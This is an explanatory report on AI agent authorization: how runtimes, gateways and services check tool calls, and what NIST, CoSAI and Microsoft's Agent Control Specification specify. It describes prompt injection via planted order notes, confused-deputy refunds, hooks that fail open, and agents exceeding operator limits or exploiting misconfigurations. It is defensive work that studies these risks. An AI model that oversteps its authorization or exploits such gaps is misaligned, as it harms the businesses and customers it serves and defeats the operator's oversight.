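# Should AI agent security standards be framework-neutral? Common authorization interfaces and the standards bodies' approach

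## How an AI agent's action is checked, and what framework-neutral means

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks the next action and ordinary software carries it out. The model produces only text, so it acts by outputting a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The software around the model, called the runtime, reads that request and runs the function. Developers can write this software themselves or start from an agent framework, a software library such as LangChain or CrewAI that supplies the loop between model and tools.

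A company that gives an agent access to email, files or money needs a way to stop a wrong tool call before it runs, and each agent framework provides its own. The policy question is whether a security standard should define one authorization interface that works unchanged in any framework, or state the result a deployment must achieve and leave the interface to the framework makers.

### One refund, step by step

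Suppose a customer tells a shop's support agent that a lamp arrived broken and asks for 50 dollars back. The runtime sends the model the conversation and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a format for its arguments. The model outputs a call to `issue_refund` with order 8812, amount 50 and currency USD. The runtime parses this text, attaches the shop's credential and sends a request to the payment service, which moves the money and returns a confirmation. The runtime adds the confirmation to the conversation, and the model writes a reply to the customer.

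The model doesn't move money itself; it outputs a tool call, which the runtime executes. If an error or an attacker causes the model to output an amount of 5,000 instead of 50, a runtime without checks will execute that call in the same way. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) treat the tool call as the moment that security has to cover, because it involves four parties that may all be different: the person who made the request, the software that chose the action, the runtime that holds the credential and the service that receives the request.

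Many runtimes reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic introduced it in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems, according to Granados's *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (2026). A tool provider runs an MCP server. The runtime can fetch the server's list of tools, and it calls a tool by sending a message with the method `tools/call`, the tool's name and the arguments. When the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released the current version on 28 July 2026, it reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits.

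The Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines how a tool call is sent but not who approves it. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but it uses the word SHOULD, which in standards allows exceptions. It also doesn't require any particular way for users to take part.

### Where a check can sit

Suppose the shop's rule is that the agent may refund up to 100 dollars on an order belonging to the customer in the conversation, and that a supervisor must approve anything larger. The 50-dollar refund should pass. The check can go in four main places.

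The easiest place to put the check is the model. The shop writes the rule into the model's instructions, and the model can apply it to the whole conversation. But text an attacker plants in an email or an order note can override those instructions, which is called prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues acknowledge that training makes models propose unauthorized actions less often, but they don't count a prompt as enforcement, because the model's compliance is probabilistic and leaves no evidence that anyone applied a policy.

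A hook is a point at which the runtime pauses and lets other code inspect, block or change a complete tool call before it runs. That code can compare the amount with 100 and look up whether order 8812 belongs to this customer, since the runtime has both the call and the conversation. However, the hook covers only the calls that pass through this runtime's own loop, and it fits only one framework.

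A gateway is a separate server between a company's agents and their tools, and one gateway can cover agents from several frameworks. The July version of Model Context Protocol repeats the method and tool name in the HTTP headers so that a gateway can route and authorize requests from the headers alone. The headers aren't enough to check the refund rule, however. They show that the call is to `issue_refund`, but the amount is in the message body, and the customer's identity may not be in the message at all.

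Finally, the payment service can refuse the request. An agent can't get around a limit enforced there without breaking into the service. Under the July version of MCP, a server can also respond to a call by asking for more input, such as a confirmation from the user, and the client then repeats the call with that input attached. But the service often receives only the shop's credential, with nothing to show which customer asked for what.

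Surapani and colleagues find the same trade-off across six placements (they add a wrapper around the individual tool and a sandbox around the whole process). Checks closer to the resource enforce a firmer boundary than checks closer to the model, but have less context. A sandbox can stop a command that wipes a disk, but it lacks the context to judge whether the user wanted an email sent. The researchers recommend layering the checks, which seems right, but the shop may then have to express its one refund rule several times, even within its own company.

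### Who is calling, and whether the call is allowed

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines whether that party may do what it requests. The payment service can authenticate the shop's agent and still have no basis for deciding whether to allow the 50-dollar transaction.

In a worked example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent for the cheapest flight to Tokyo, for up to 1,500 dollars, and a sub-agent is about to charge 847 dollars to the user's card. Existing credentials can identify the sub-agent to the payment service and partly limit the amount. However, the token does not record how authority passed from the user to the sub-agent, and the review found no standard way to withdraw that authority if the user cancels halfway.

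The word "authorization" causes some confusion here. Most of the many authorization changes in the July release of Model Context Protocol concern how a client program obtains and protects its credentials. For instance, a client must now check which server issued a response before it redeems a login code. These fixes are useful, but they don't help determine whether a refund is within the shop's limit.

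Access-control engineers split the refund check into two jobs. The enforcement point stops or releases the action. The decision point applies the policy and returns a verdict, such as allow, deny, modify or ask a human. In a small system, the same ten lines of code may do both jobs. In a large company, each of thirty agents may have a hook as its enforcement point, with one policy server as the decision point for all of them. This lets the company write its refund rule once, but it works only if every hook can send requests in a form the server accepts and act on the verdicts it returns.

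### The hooks that already exist

Runtimes already have hooks of this kind. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has `PreToolUse`, which runs after the model has written the arguments and before the tool runs. Docker's *Hooks* describes a hook with nearly the same name, `pre_tool_use`, in Docker's agent runtime. Strands Agents' *Interventions* and Dapr's *Hooks and Human-in-the-Loop*, the guides for two open-source frameworks, both use `before_tool_call`. LangChain's *on_tool_start* documents an older callback, and its *Custom middleware* describes a newer mechanism, `wrap_tool_call`, which surrounds the tool and can prevent it from running.

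| Runtime and hook | Possible answers | When two hooks disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, `PreToolUse` | allow, deny, ask, defer; can also change the arguments | deny beats defer, then ask, then allow |
| Docker, `pre_tool_use` | allow, deny, ask; can also change the arguments | deny beats ask, then allow |
| Strands Agents, `before_tool_call` | proceed, deny, guide, confirm, transform | deny beats confirm, then guide, transform, proceed |
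| Dapr, `before_tool_call` | proceed, mutate, skip, deny, require approval | the first answer other than "proceed" wins |
| LangChain, `on_tool_start` | none | no verdicts to compare |
| LangChain, `wrap_tool_call` | no fixed list; the code runs the tool or does not | the first hook surrounds the rest and can stop the call before they run |

Some differences between frameworks are only in vocabulary, while others change what happens to the refund. "Ask", "confirm" and "require approval" all mean pausing for a human, and a developer can translate a plain refusal from one framework to another in a few lines. Dapr hooks apply unchanged even when Claude's own agent software runs the agent.

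A refund request illustrates the right-hand column. The shop has two hooks, one that sends refunds over 100 dollars to a supervisor and one that refuses any refund on an account with a fraud flag. A 300-dollar request arrives from a flagged account. In Claude Code, the refusal takes precedence. In Dapr, if the developer registered the supervisor hook first, Dapr stops at its answer and never runs the fraud hook, so a supervisor can approve a refund that the fraud rule forbids.

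Or suppose the shop prefers to reduce large refunds to 100 dollars, and the hook returns only the new amount. Docker treats this as a patch and keeps the order number, while Dapr replaces the whole set of arguments and loses it.

A careless translation between frameworks does the most harm when a check fails. If the script with the refund rule crashes, Docker blocks the call, while Claude Code normally lets it continue to the ordinary permission rules unless the operator has set `onFailure` to "block". Strands Agents aborts the run by default, but each handler can be set to proceed or deny instead. LangChain's callbacks raise the error only if `raise_error` is turned on. Claude Code and Docker both pass the tool's name and arguments to the script as JSON, and both treat an exit code of 2 as a refusal, so a developer could move a simple script between them with little change. A script moved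 from Docker to Claude Code, however, would go from failing closed to failing open by default. Moving a script the other way is also risky, because Docker skips `pre_tool_use` for calls that its settings approve automatically. Docker provides a separate event, `tool_guard`, for checks that have to run every time.

Dapr replays an agent's workflow after a crash, so a `before_tool_call` hook must give the same result each time and must not perform external I/O. A hook that queries a central policy server breaks that rule.

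Other frameworks have their own ways of checking an action. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* divides checks between automatic tool guardrails and human approvals, and Pydantic AI has a hook that runs before a tool's arguments are validated. In LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, a reviewer can approve, edit, reject or respond, and the model receives a "respond" message as a successful tool result. A developer who mapped "deny" to "respond" would therefore give the model evidence that the refund went through. Surapani and colleagues conclude that good mechanisms exist for particular set-ups, but that no standard placement, protocol or compliance rule ensures that every call in every framework passes an independent check.

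### Neutral about what?

A standard is "framework-neutral" in the strict sense if it can be used unchanged with any framework, runtime or model an agent is built on. People also use "neutral" for two other properties, and a standard can have one of the three without the others.

One kind of neutrality concerns the policy engine, the software that acts as the decision point. Strands Agents offers a ready-made handler for Cedar, a language for writing access rules. A standard that required every decision to come from Cedar could work in all frameworks and still tie every company to one engine.

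The other is neutrality about the protocol that carries the call. A hook in Dapr receives a field that records whether a tool is a local function, an MCP tool or one that comes from an OpenAPI description of a web service. If `issue_refund` is a local function that contacts the payment company directly, there is no MCP message for an MCP gateway to inspect. So the gateway is framework-neutral, but it only covers calls made over MCP. `PreToolUse` covers both built-in tools and MCP tools, but only inside Claude Code.

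Standards also differ in whether they prescribe an interface or a result. An interface standard would specify the fields that describe the refund and the verdicts that can come back, and a tester would check it by sending sample messages and comparing the replies. A results standard would require a supervisor's approval, and a record of that approval, for any refund above 100 dollars, and a tester would check it by trying to get such a refund through without approval. As Surapani and colleagues read it, the European Union's AI Act takes the results approach, requiring record-keeping, traceability and human oversight for high-risk systems without prescribing an architecture. A runtime could pass either test and fail the other. A hook that formats every message correctly but lets calls through when it crashes meets the interface standard but not the results standard. A framework with a wholly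 private hook may block every forbidden refund without meeting the interface standard.

Agent security standards could be framework-neutral in the interfaces they specify or only in the results they require. One proposal is to put a common checkpoint in every agent runtime, with the same inputs and verdicts, and specifications for such a checkpoint already exist. A narrower proposal would standardize only the message in which an enforcement point describes an action and the decision point's answer, and let each framework choose where to place its checkpoints. A third would set required outcomes, as performance-based rules do in other fields, and leave interfaces to the frameworks.

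## What standards bodies have specified so far and what they leave open

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) spent much of 2026 working on agent security. It has asked companies which controls work, listed existing identity protocols and published principles for access decisions. It has not defined the message a runtime sends to request permission for a tool call, or the verdicts it can receive, so a shop still can't build its refund check to an official NIST specification.

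NIST's guidelines on agents are voluntary. Two of its centres do most of the work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) studies the security of AI models and agents, and the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example systems from commercial products and publishes how it built them. In the autumn, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, an executive order now has federal agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "AI".

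### The January questions

CAISI opened its inquiry on 8 January 2026 with NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026; docket NIST-2025-0035). The request covered only agents that can cause lasting changes outside themselves, which includes the refund agent but excludes a chatbot that only answers questions. It focused on risks that come from the model rather than ordinary software flaws. These risks include hostile text, poisoned training data, planted backdoors, and models that pursue the wrong objective without having been attacked.

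Many of CAISI's questions concern controls and how well they work. It sorted controls by whether they act on the model, on the system around it (such as tool restrictions) or through human oversight (such as approvals for consequential actions). It also asked how much a control's effectiveness varies with the "agent scaffold software", the code that equips a model with tools. That question bears directly on framework neutrality. For example, Docker and Claude Code treat a crashed hook differently, and a shared message format wouldn't remove that difference unless it also specified what happens when a hook crashes.

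CAISI did not ask whether frameworks should share an interface, though. Its closest questions were about which existing guidelines apply, what hinders companies from adopting them, and what tools would speed adoption. Respondents could propose a common checkpoint, but nothing prompted those who disliked the idea to explain why, so the docket is a poor guide to how much support either view has.

Comments closed on 9 March. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a roundup for the Technology Policy Institute, counted over 80 substantive ones. CAISI staff reviewed the responses, and their *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents bring new threats, that security worries hold back adoption, and that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. Respondents wanted the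 government to provide implementation guidance, help with sharing information, and promote standards. The request for standards leaves the question of framework neutrality largely open, because a company that wants one mandatory checkpoint and a company that wants to keep its own hooks can both ask NIST to promote standards.

### An initiative that leaves the protocols to industry

With the inquiry still open, CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three pillars:

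- industry-led development of agent standards, with US leadership in international standards bodies
- open-source agent protocols that communities develop and maintain
- research on agent security and identity

NIST warns that without confidence in agents and interoperability among them, innovators may face a fragmented ecosystem and slow adoption. It describes interoperability between agents, and between agents and the digital resources they use. MCP already provides much of this. The initiative also has room for another kind of interoperability, in which a hook can query any company's policy server, but the announcement doesn't mention it.

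NIST is clearer about who should write the protocols. According to the programme's own page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST's role is to hold technical meetings and look for gaps so that it can write voluntary guidelines to inform the industry's standards. The National Science Foundation funds work on open-source protocols and their security. So if the initiative produces a common authorization interface, companies or open-source projects will probably have designed it.

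One part of the research pillar could support a results standard instead. NIST says it develops security evaluations to inform protocol development and help consumers compare products. Evaluators could try to get a $5,000 refund from refund agents built on five different frameworks and publish the scores, even if the frameworks had nothing in common.

### Six identity standards and one refund

The NCCoE's concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), is more concrete. It was open for comment from 5 February to 2 April, and it proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents and listed the standards the NCCoE was considering. The 50-dollar refund example shows what each standard would do.

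SPIFFE, a framework for giving running programs cryptographic identities, would let the payment service distinguish the shop's agent from other programs. SCIM, a standard for managing accounts across systems, would create the agent's account and remove it when the shop retires the agent. OpenID Connect would establish which customer has signed in. OAuth would supply the token the agent presents with its request, and MCP would carry the request.

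Next Generation Access Control (NGAC) is the only one of the six standards whose main purpose is to express access policies. It represents a policy as a graph that connects users, objects and their attributes. Such a graph could express the rule that an agent may refund only orders that belong to the customer it is serving. The 100-dollar limit looks harder to express, since the amount is a property of the request and not of the agent or the order.

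Booth and colleagues don't say where in a runtime the enforcement point would sit, or how it would describe the refund to an NGAC policy. They do plan to apply NIST's older guidance on zero trust, an approach in which a system checks each request instead of trusting everything inside the company network. That guidance already separates enforcement points from decision points. But because it specifies only an architecture, two products can both follow it and still be unable to exchange messages.

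The designer of a common interface would have to answer some of the questions the paper asks reviewers: how an agent can convey the intent of its actions, how it can prove it has authority for a specific action, and how a company can grant least privilege when it can't fully predict what the agent will need to do. The paper also raises the case of an agent that gains new tools partway through its work and combines data from them. A user might have a right to see each piece of data but not the combined answer, and a check that looks at one tool call at a time could miss this.

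The paper limited the project's first phase to agents inside an enterprise, "where greater control and visibility can be maintained", and left out agents from untrusted sources. That is a sensible place to start, but it makes the interface problem look easier than it is. A company that runs its own agents can choose the frameworks and configure each hook, while a shop that receives a refund request from a customer's personal agent can't do either.

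The concept paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a session description from the identity industry conference Identiverse. The project's planned final output is a practice guide that shows how NCCoE engineers assembled example systems in their laboratory. Such a guide can be very useful to a company that buys the same products, but it isn't an interface standard, because another vendor's product could use entirely different messages and still do the job legitimately. Booth and colleagues also want to pass what they learn to standards developers, which is the likelier route from this project to a common interface.

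### Tokens and single actions

On 27 August, NIST came closer to addressing individual actions with *Back to the Future*, a blog post that draws on those comments. In it, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo argue that companies deploying agents are repeating old mistakes. Users give agents their own passwords, and developers give agents keys that stay valid for months and allow far more access than the task requires. Fisher and Galluzzo say existing standards offer a starting point for fixing much of this, and they name several newer specifications that go further.

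An ordinary OAuth token carries a broad permission, such as "may issue refunds". With Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, a shop's software can ask for a token that covers only a refund of up to 50 dollars on order 8812. The extension gives the request a structure but lets each service define its own fields, so two payment companies may describe the same refund differently. Transaction Tokens, which are still in development, would carry the details of an authorization along a chain of agents so that each agent can receive less authority than the one before it.

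The post also mentions, in one sentence, AuthZEN, the OpenID Foundation's standard interface between enforcement points and decision points. This is the nearest NIST has come to naming an interface of the kind in dispute. Fisher and Galluzzo describe what AuthZEN makes possible but don't tell framework makers to adopt it. The February list didn't include it, but NIST's identity specialists evidently regard a common format for asking whether an action is authorized as part of the solution, and they say that efforts to evolve these standards will inform the NCCoE project.

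A narrow token does not replace a check on each call. Suppose the token allows refunds of up to 50 dollars on order 8812 for the next ten minutes. An agent stuck in a loop could issue the refund four times, and every call would be within the token's terms. Either the payment service or a decision point that sees each call has to count the refunds. Several commenters on the post, some of them with products to sell, raised a related objection. One wrote that authorization happens at a point in time, while the agent goes on to switch tools, delegate and find other routes to its goal. Another pointed out that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access.

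A third reader mentioned that ISO, the international standards organization, is working on standards for agent "harnesses", a common name for the software around the model, and suggested adding identity requirements to those standards. A passing comment is weak evidence of what ISO will produce. But unlike the identity standards on NIST's list, a harness standard could cover the runtime, where the hooks are.

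Fisher and Galluzzo are also wary of human approval. When an agent asks too often, people start to click "allow" by reflex, as they do when an attacker floods them with login prompts. This makes it hard to judge security by the interface alone. If a decision point answered "ask a human" to all 400 of the shop's daily refunds, every verdict would be valid, but the supervisor would probably be approving them unread by the end of the week.

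### The October tenets

On 27 October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed the earlier criticism with ten tenets for the systems that manage agents' identities. This time the tenets covered consumer uses as well as enterprise ones. Booth wrote the paper with Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy of MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government.

Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes NIST's main principles. Under them, each agent has its own identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable by the company. Humans get involved when the stakes are higher, and a tamper-evident record that the agent can't alter tracks its actions.

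Two of the tenets bear most directly on how a runtime should check a tool call. One of them, policy separation, means keeping an agent's permissions separate from its decisions about what to try. In the shop, the 100-dollar limit would sit in a policy outside the model, where neither confused reasoning nor planted text could change it. A limit that exists only in the model's instructions would violate this tenet. NIST states that "guardrails alone are insufficient".

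The other is that access decisions should be deterministic. This most naturally means that the same request under the same policy always gets the same answer. That would rule out using a second language model's judgment of whether a refund looks reasonable as the access decision. The second model could still raise an alarm or send a doubtful case to a supervisor.

NIST's example of the tenets in combination is the confused deputy attack, in which someone who lacks authority gets a program that has it to act for them. Suppose an attacker plants a note telling the agent to refund order 9130, which belongs to someone else. The agent holds the shop's credential, so the payment service would normally accept the call. NIST's answer combines four tenets:

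- Delegation puts the customer's identity into the request, which shows that this customer doesn't own order 9130.
- Least privilege limits the agent's token to the customer's own orders.
- Policy separation keeps the note from rewriting the rule.
- Deterministic decisions prevent clever wording from getting a different answer.

Removing one of these can make the others ineffective. Without delegation, for instance, even a deterministic policy has no customer to compare the order with.

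The tenets give some support to a common interface but don't require one. Once the policy is outside the model, some software has to send the proposed action to the policy check and return the decision. But a ten-line function in a Strands Agents hook can do this, and so can a limit inside the payment service. Either could satisfy the tenets, regardless of what it called the amount field.

NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet, and its project is meant to close that gap. Delegation and revocation are likely weak points, given the gaps Surapani and colleagues found there. Under the proposal to regulate by outcome, a regulator that made all ten tenets compulsory today would require more than the standards can support, and companies would have to fill the difference with private mechanisms that don't work together.

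FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* reports that in September the NCCoE outlined a planned demonstration of how agents can be identified, authenticated and authorized in a DevSecOps environment. DevSecOps is software development with security checks built into each stage. Merging code and deploying a new version are quite different from issuing refunds, so a description of actions that works in the demonstration may not work for a shop. The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as soliciting comments, now on a rolling basis instead of to a deadline.

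### Guidance for when an agent goes wrong

NIST's separate work on incidents comes closer to covering the systems around a running agent. On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published "Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation". The ten practices are voluntary, and the agencies wrote them mainly for organizations that train or test agents on long tasks with little supervision.

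National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes controls that the agencies recommend preparing in advance. These include least-privilege access, single-use infrastructure, and strict lists of permitted network destinations, with traffic routed through a monitored gateway. The agencies tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. The gateway provides a place to check agents' actions, but it works at the level of network destinations. If it permits connections to the payment service, it would allow a 5,000-dollar refund as readily as a 50-dollar one unless someone also configured it to enforce the shop's refund rule.

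The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits, and their examples include unauthorized financial transactions. They count actions caused by prompt injection as instructed. If the refund agent pays out $5,000 through its own error, that could be a control incident, but if a planted note caused the same payment, the agencies would not treat it primarily as one. This distinction doesn't matter for an authorization check, because the amount is over the limit in both cases.

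In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece published on 3 December, Parnes (2026) objects that the layers of monitoring in the same document leave out identity and OAuth grants, the permissions that let one program into another company's service. The objection seems fair if the aim is to protect outsiders. A runaway agent with a valid grant looks like an ordinary customer to the payment company, and the grants themselves are the records that would reveal the problem.

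NIST based its plans for the next round of incident work on a 14 May workshop with more than 400 participants. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants pointed out that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can reach many tools and connected services. They wanted containment based on what the agent is authorized to do, and better ways to revoke its credentials. They also asked for common formats for documenting and reporting incidents after they occur.

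MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* adds that NIST may establish common concepts and practices for tracing what AI systems do, which could also matter for authorization. To compare a trace from Dapr with one from LangChain, an investigator needs both to record "issued a refund of 50 dollars on order 8812" in the same way. A shared format for such records would define much of an action schema, though a decision point needs some fields that a log can omit.

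### Other official and industry guidance

Intelligence and cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance, "Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services", which the NSA announced on 30 April. Edwards (2026), in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*, reports that the guidance groups the risks into five kinds, including privilege and accountability, and gives best practices for each stage from design to operation. The agencies advise organizations to introduce agents gradually, monitor them rigorously and keep them under human oversight. A company could follow this advice using any framework's existing hooks.

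The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group under the standards organization OASIS, is more specific. Its *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), which its steering committee approved on 20 March, uses the MUST and SHOULD of a technical standard. Organizations MUST check authorization at each hop in a chain of agents and again at the final tool or data system. They SHOULD keep their existing identity providers, OAuth setup and policy engines as the main means of control.

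For the shop, this means checking the refund in the runtime, at the gateway and at the payment service. The coalition again cites the confused deputy problem, since a check at the entrance can't show what a later agent will do with the authority it receives. The requirement strengthens the practical case for a common question format because the shop has to express its rule in more places. The coalition, too, reuses existing protocols where it can, and recommends OAuth with Rich Authorization Requests for fine-grained permissions.

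It also lists what an authorization decision should consider: the principal, the action, the resource and the conditions. That list is close to the outline of an action schema, but the coalition's example actions (read, write, approve and execute) can overlap. A refund writes to the payment record, but an engineer could also reasonably say that the agent executes a payment or approves a claim. If one framework reports "write" and another reports "execute", a policy that mentions only one of them will treat identical refunds differently.

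The coalition and NIST may also conflict on how decisions should work. The coalition wants policies to use behavioural analytics and anomaly detection, and to reassess permissions continuously. Such a policy could allow the agent's 50-dollar refund at 10:00 and deny it at 10:05 because a risk score rose. The decision can still be deterministic if the risk score is one of the policy's inputs and the same inputs always produce the same answer. A common interface would then need to specify whether the request carries the score or the decision point fetches it.

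The coalition also states a result for revocation but leaves the mechanism open. When a company withdraws a delegation, all the delegations below it SHOULD lapse, either through a central service or through messages announcing the withdrawal. If the shop uses a central service and the payment company waits for messages, the payment company could continue to accept a cancelled authority even though both have followed the guidance.

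The documents stood as follows in early December 2026.

| Body | Document | Status | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST (CAISI) | Request for information, 8 January | Closed; summary published | Nothing; it asks about controls | Whether frameworks should share an interface |
| Booth and colleagues (NCCoE) | Concept paper, 5 February | Comment period closed; project continues | Existing protocols to try, including OAuth and MCP | Where a runtime checks a call and how it describes it |
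| NIST (CAISI) | AI Agent Standards Initiative, 17 February | Under way | Industry and open-source projects lead | Which protocols they should write |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Agentic identity paper, 20 March | Version 1.0 | Checks at every hop; reuse of existing protocols | Shared names for actions; one way to revoke |
| Five nations' agencies | Joint guidance, 30 April | Published | Good practice | Choice of interface |
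| NIST | Identity blog post, 27 August | Published | Nothing binding; it mentions AuthZEN | Whether the NCCoE will use AuthZEN |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Key Practices, 16 October | Voluntary | Least privilege and a monitored gateway | Rules for individual tool calls |
| Booth and co-authors | Ten design tenets, 27 October | Practice guide to follow | Outcomes, including separate policy and deterministic decisions | Request format, verdicts and placement |

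## The case for a common checkpoint inside every agent runtime

Official guidance doesn't specify where a runtime should check a refund or how it should describe the refund to that check. At its launch in May 2026, the Agent Control Standard project argued that governance frameworks all call for visibility, a way to intervene and controls an auditor can examine, but that none specifies how to implement them.

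The project aims to have every runtime pause at the same points, describe what is about to happen in the same format, and accept the same verdicts. Microsoft proposed something similar a few days later, and a Toronto company, APort Technologies, had published a narrower design in March.

### Writing the refund rule once

Suppose the shop now runs five agents on five frameworks, and its security team has 20 rules. With private hooks, developers must write and test 100 pieces of code. With a common checkpoint, they write 20 rules and at most five adapters to connect each framework's hook to the common format. Other companies can reuse the adapters. When the shop lowers its refund limit from 100 dollars to 80, it edits one line instead of five, and an auditor can find the limit in one file. If a team moves its agent from LangChain to CrewAI, it keeps the rules.

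Microsoft says its customers were already stitching checks together all over their code, and that every team had built some version of the same thing. Besides prompts, it describes four places where the rules end up:

- Rules in the agent's own code are firmer than prompts, but hard to audit and hard to move.
- Classifiers that scan for suspicious text often don't know which tool is about to run.
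- The frameworks' own guardrails have the right shape, but someone has to rewrite them for each framework.
- General policy engines, such as Open Policy Agent (OPA) and Cedar, answer structured questions reliably but have no model of an agent's loop, so other software has to decide when to consult them and what to send.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) cites a survey in which 27.2% of engineering teams had abandoned their framework's authorization and gone back to custom, hardcoded logic.

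When Gen, the company behind Norton antivirus, built protection for agent platforms, it found that an action it could block on one platform was invisible on another because the second platform never reported it. This is probably the best argument for standardizing the hooks themselves, because a developer can translate one framework's "ask" into another's "confirm" but can't translate an event that the runtime doesn't report.

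Agent platforms differ widely in how they let developers check tool calls. Geordie, a security company that works with Microsoft, reviewed the public documentation of four vendors' platforms for its *Agent Control Field Guide* (2026). It counted 31 hook events in Anthropic's agent software, including one before each tool call. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can return a proposed call to the developer's application for checking, but the developer has to turn this on for each group of actions. Microsoft's platforms have approval settings for individual tools but no global checkpoint by default. A shop that wants to check every refund before it runs therefore needs one hook on Anthropic's platform, but separate configuration for every relevant tool or group of actions on Amazon's and Microsoft's.

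Vendors also phase out platforms. According to Geordie, Amazon put the older version of Bedrock Agents into maintenance mode on 30 July 2026 and stopped accepting new agents there. A shop that had built its refund check into that service would have to rebuild it for its next agent.

Microsoft argues for placing the checkpoint inside the runtime rather than at a gateway because the runtime has more context. A credential for the chat service Slack is fine while an agent posts a meeting summary, but becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Ordinary access control would allow both calls because it checks only whether the credential may call Slack. The runtime has a record of what the agent has read, while a gateway in front of Slack has only the message.

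Microsoft, Gen and Geordie all have products to sell in this area, but the frameworks' own documentation shows the same kinds of differences they describe. Hooks differ in which verdict takes precedence and in what happens after a crash. The claim that five adapters can replace 100 pieces of code is weaker, because it holds only if every adapter reports the same refund in the same way, which is harder to achieve than a common list of hooks.

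### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

Microsoft released its Agent Control Specification on 2 June 2026 as part of its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit. The company calls it "the MCP or A2A of agent safety" in its developer conference announcement, *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026). (A2A, or Agent2Agent, is a protocol for communication between agents.) The specification is still in public preview, according to its documentation, *Agent Control Specification*, so details may change.

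The runtime, which Microsoft calls the host, remains the enforcement point. Microsoft's software acts as the decision point. A file called the manifest connects the two, and it is the part that a team carries from one framework to another. As Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* sets out, the manifest has separate blocks for:

- the policies, which developers can write in Cedar, in OPA's language Rego or for an engine of their own
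- the interception points, each with the policy that applies there
- the tools, with labels for how sensitive the data they receive may be
- the annotators, which are outside helpers such as classifiers or language models
- the approval system that receives cases for a human

A manifest can also extend a parent manifest. The shop could put its company-wide rules in the parent and let each team add its own.

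Microsoft defines eight interception points. The right-hand column shows what the shop might check at each one.

| Interception point | When the runtime pauses | A possible check for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | Before a session begins | The agent has only approved tools |
| `input` | After the customer's message arrives | The message contains no known attack text |
| `pre_model_call` | Before the model receives its prompt | No other customer's details are in the prompt |
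| `post_model_call` | After the model responds, before the runtime acts | The response doesn't contain a password or key |
| `pre_tool_call` | Before a tool runs | The refund is within the limit |
| `post_tool_call` | After a tool returns its result | An order note doesn't contain planted instructions |
| `output` | Before the customer gets the reply | The reply doesn't promise a refund that the shop refused |
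| `agent_shutdown` | Before the session closes | The session's refunds add up to the logged total |

The refund limit needs only a check at `pre_tool_call`. The case for the other seven points is that an agent can also do harm before or after a tool call. For example, a check at `post_tool_call` could catch planted text before the model reads it, and a check at `output` could stop the agent from sending one customer's address to another customer.

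At each point the runtime passes Microsoft's software a snapshot of the current context. The software reshapes it into what Microsoft calls the canonical policy input, which has the same layout whichever framework the agent uses. For the 50-dollar refund, its five fields would hold the following:

- `intervention_point` gives the stage, here `pre_tool_call`.
- `policy_target` is the thing to judge. It has a `kind` (tool arguments), a `path` that gives its location in the snapshot, and a `value`, which contains order 8812, the amount 50 and the currency USD.
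- `snapshot` is the full context from the runtime, such as the customer's identity, earlier tool calls and any approvals.
- `annotations` contains evidence that the annotators produced before the policy ran, such as a fraud score.
- `tool` gives the tool's name, `issue_refund`, with its clearance and security labels from the manifest.

A Rego policy can then compare the amount with 100 and the customer with the owner of the order. However, Microsoft's software is stateless and keeps nothing between calls that could affect a later verdict. The policy can consider the order's owner or the day's earlier refunds only if the runtime includes them in the snapshot. Microsoft fixes the five outer fields but largely leaves the contents of the snapshot to the host, so a policy that looks for the customer under `snapshot.customer` will work on all five of the shop's frameworks only if all five adapters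 put the customer there.

In the Slack case, the runtime tracks where data came from and adds a label such as "confidential" to the snapshot. The manifest gives the Slack tool a clearance, such as "internal". The policy blocks the message if the data is more sensitive than the clearance allows. This lets a company apply a rule based on what the agent has already read, which few gateways could do, but the runtime has to track the data.

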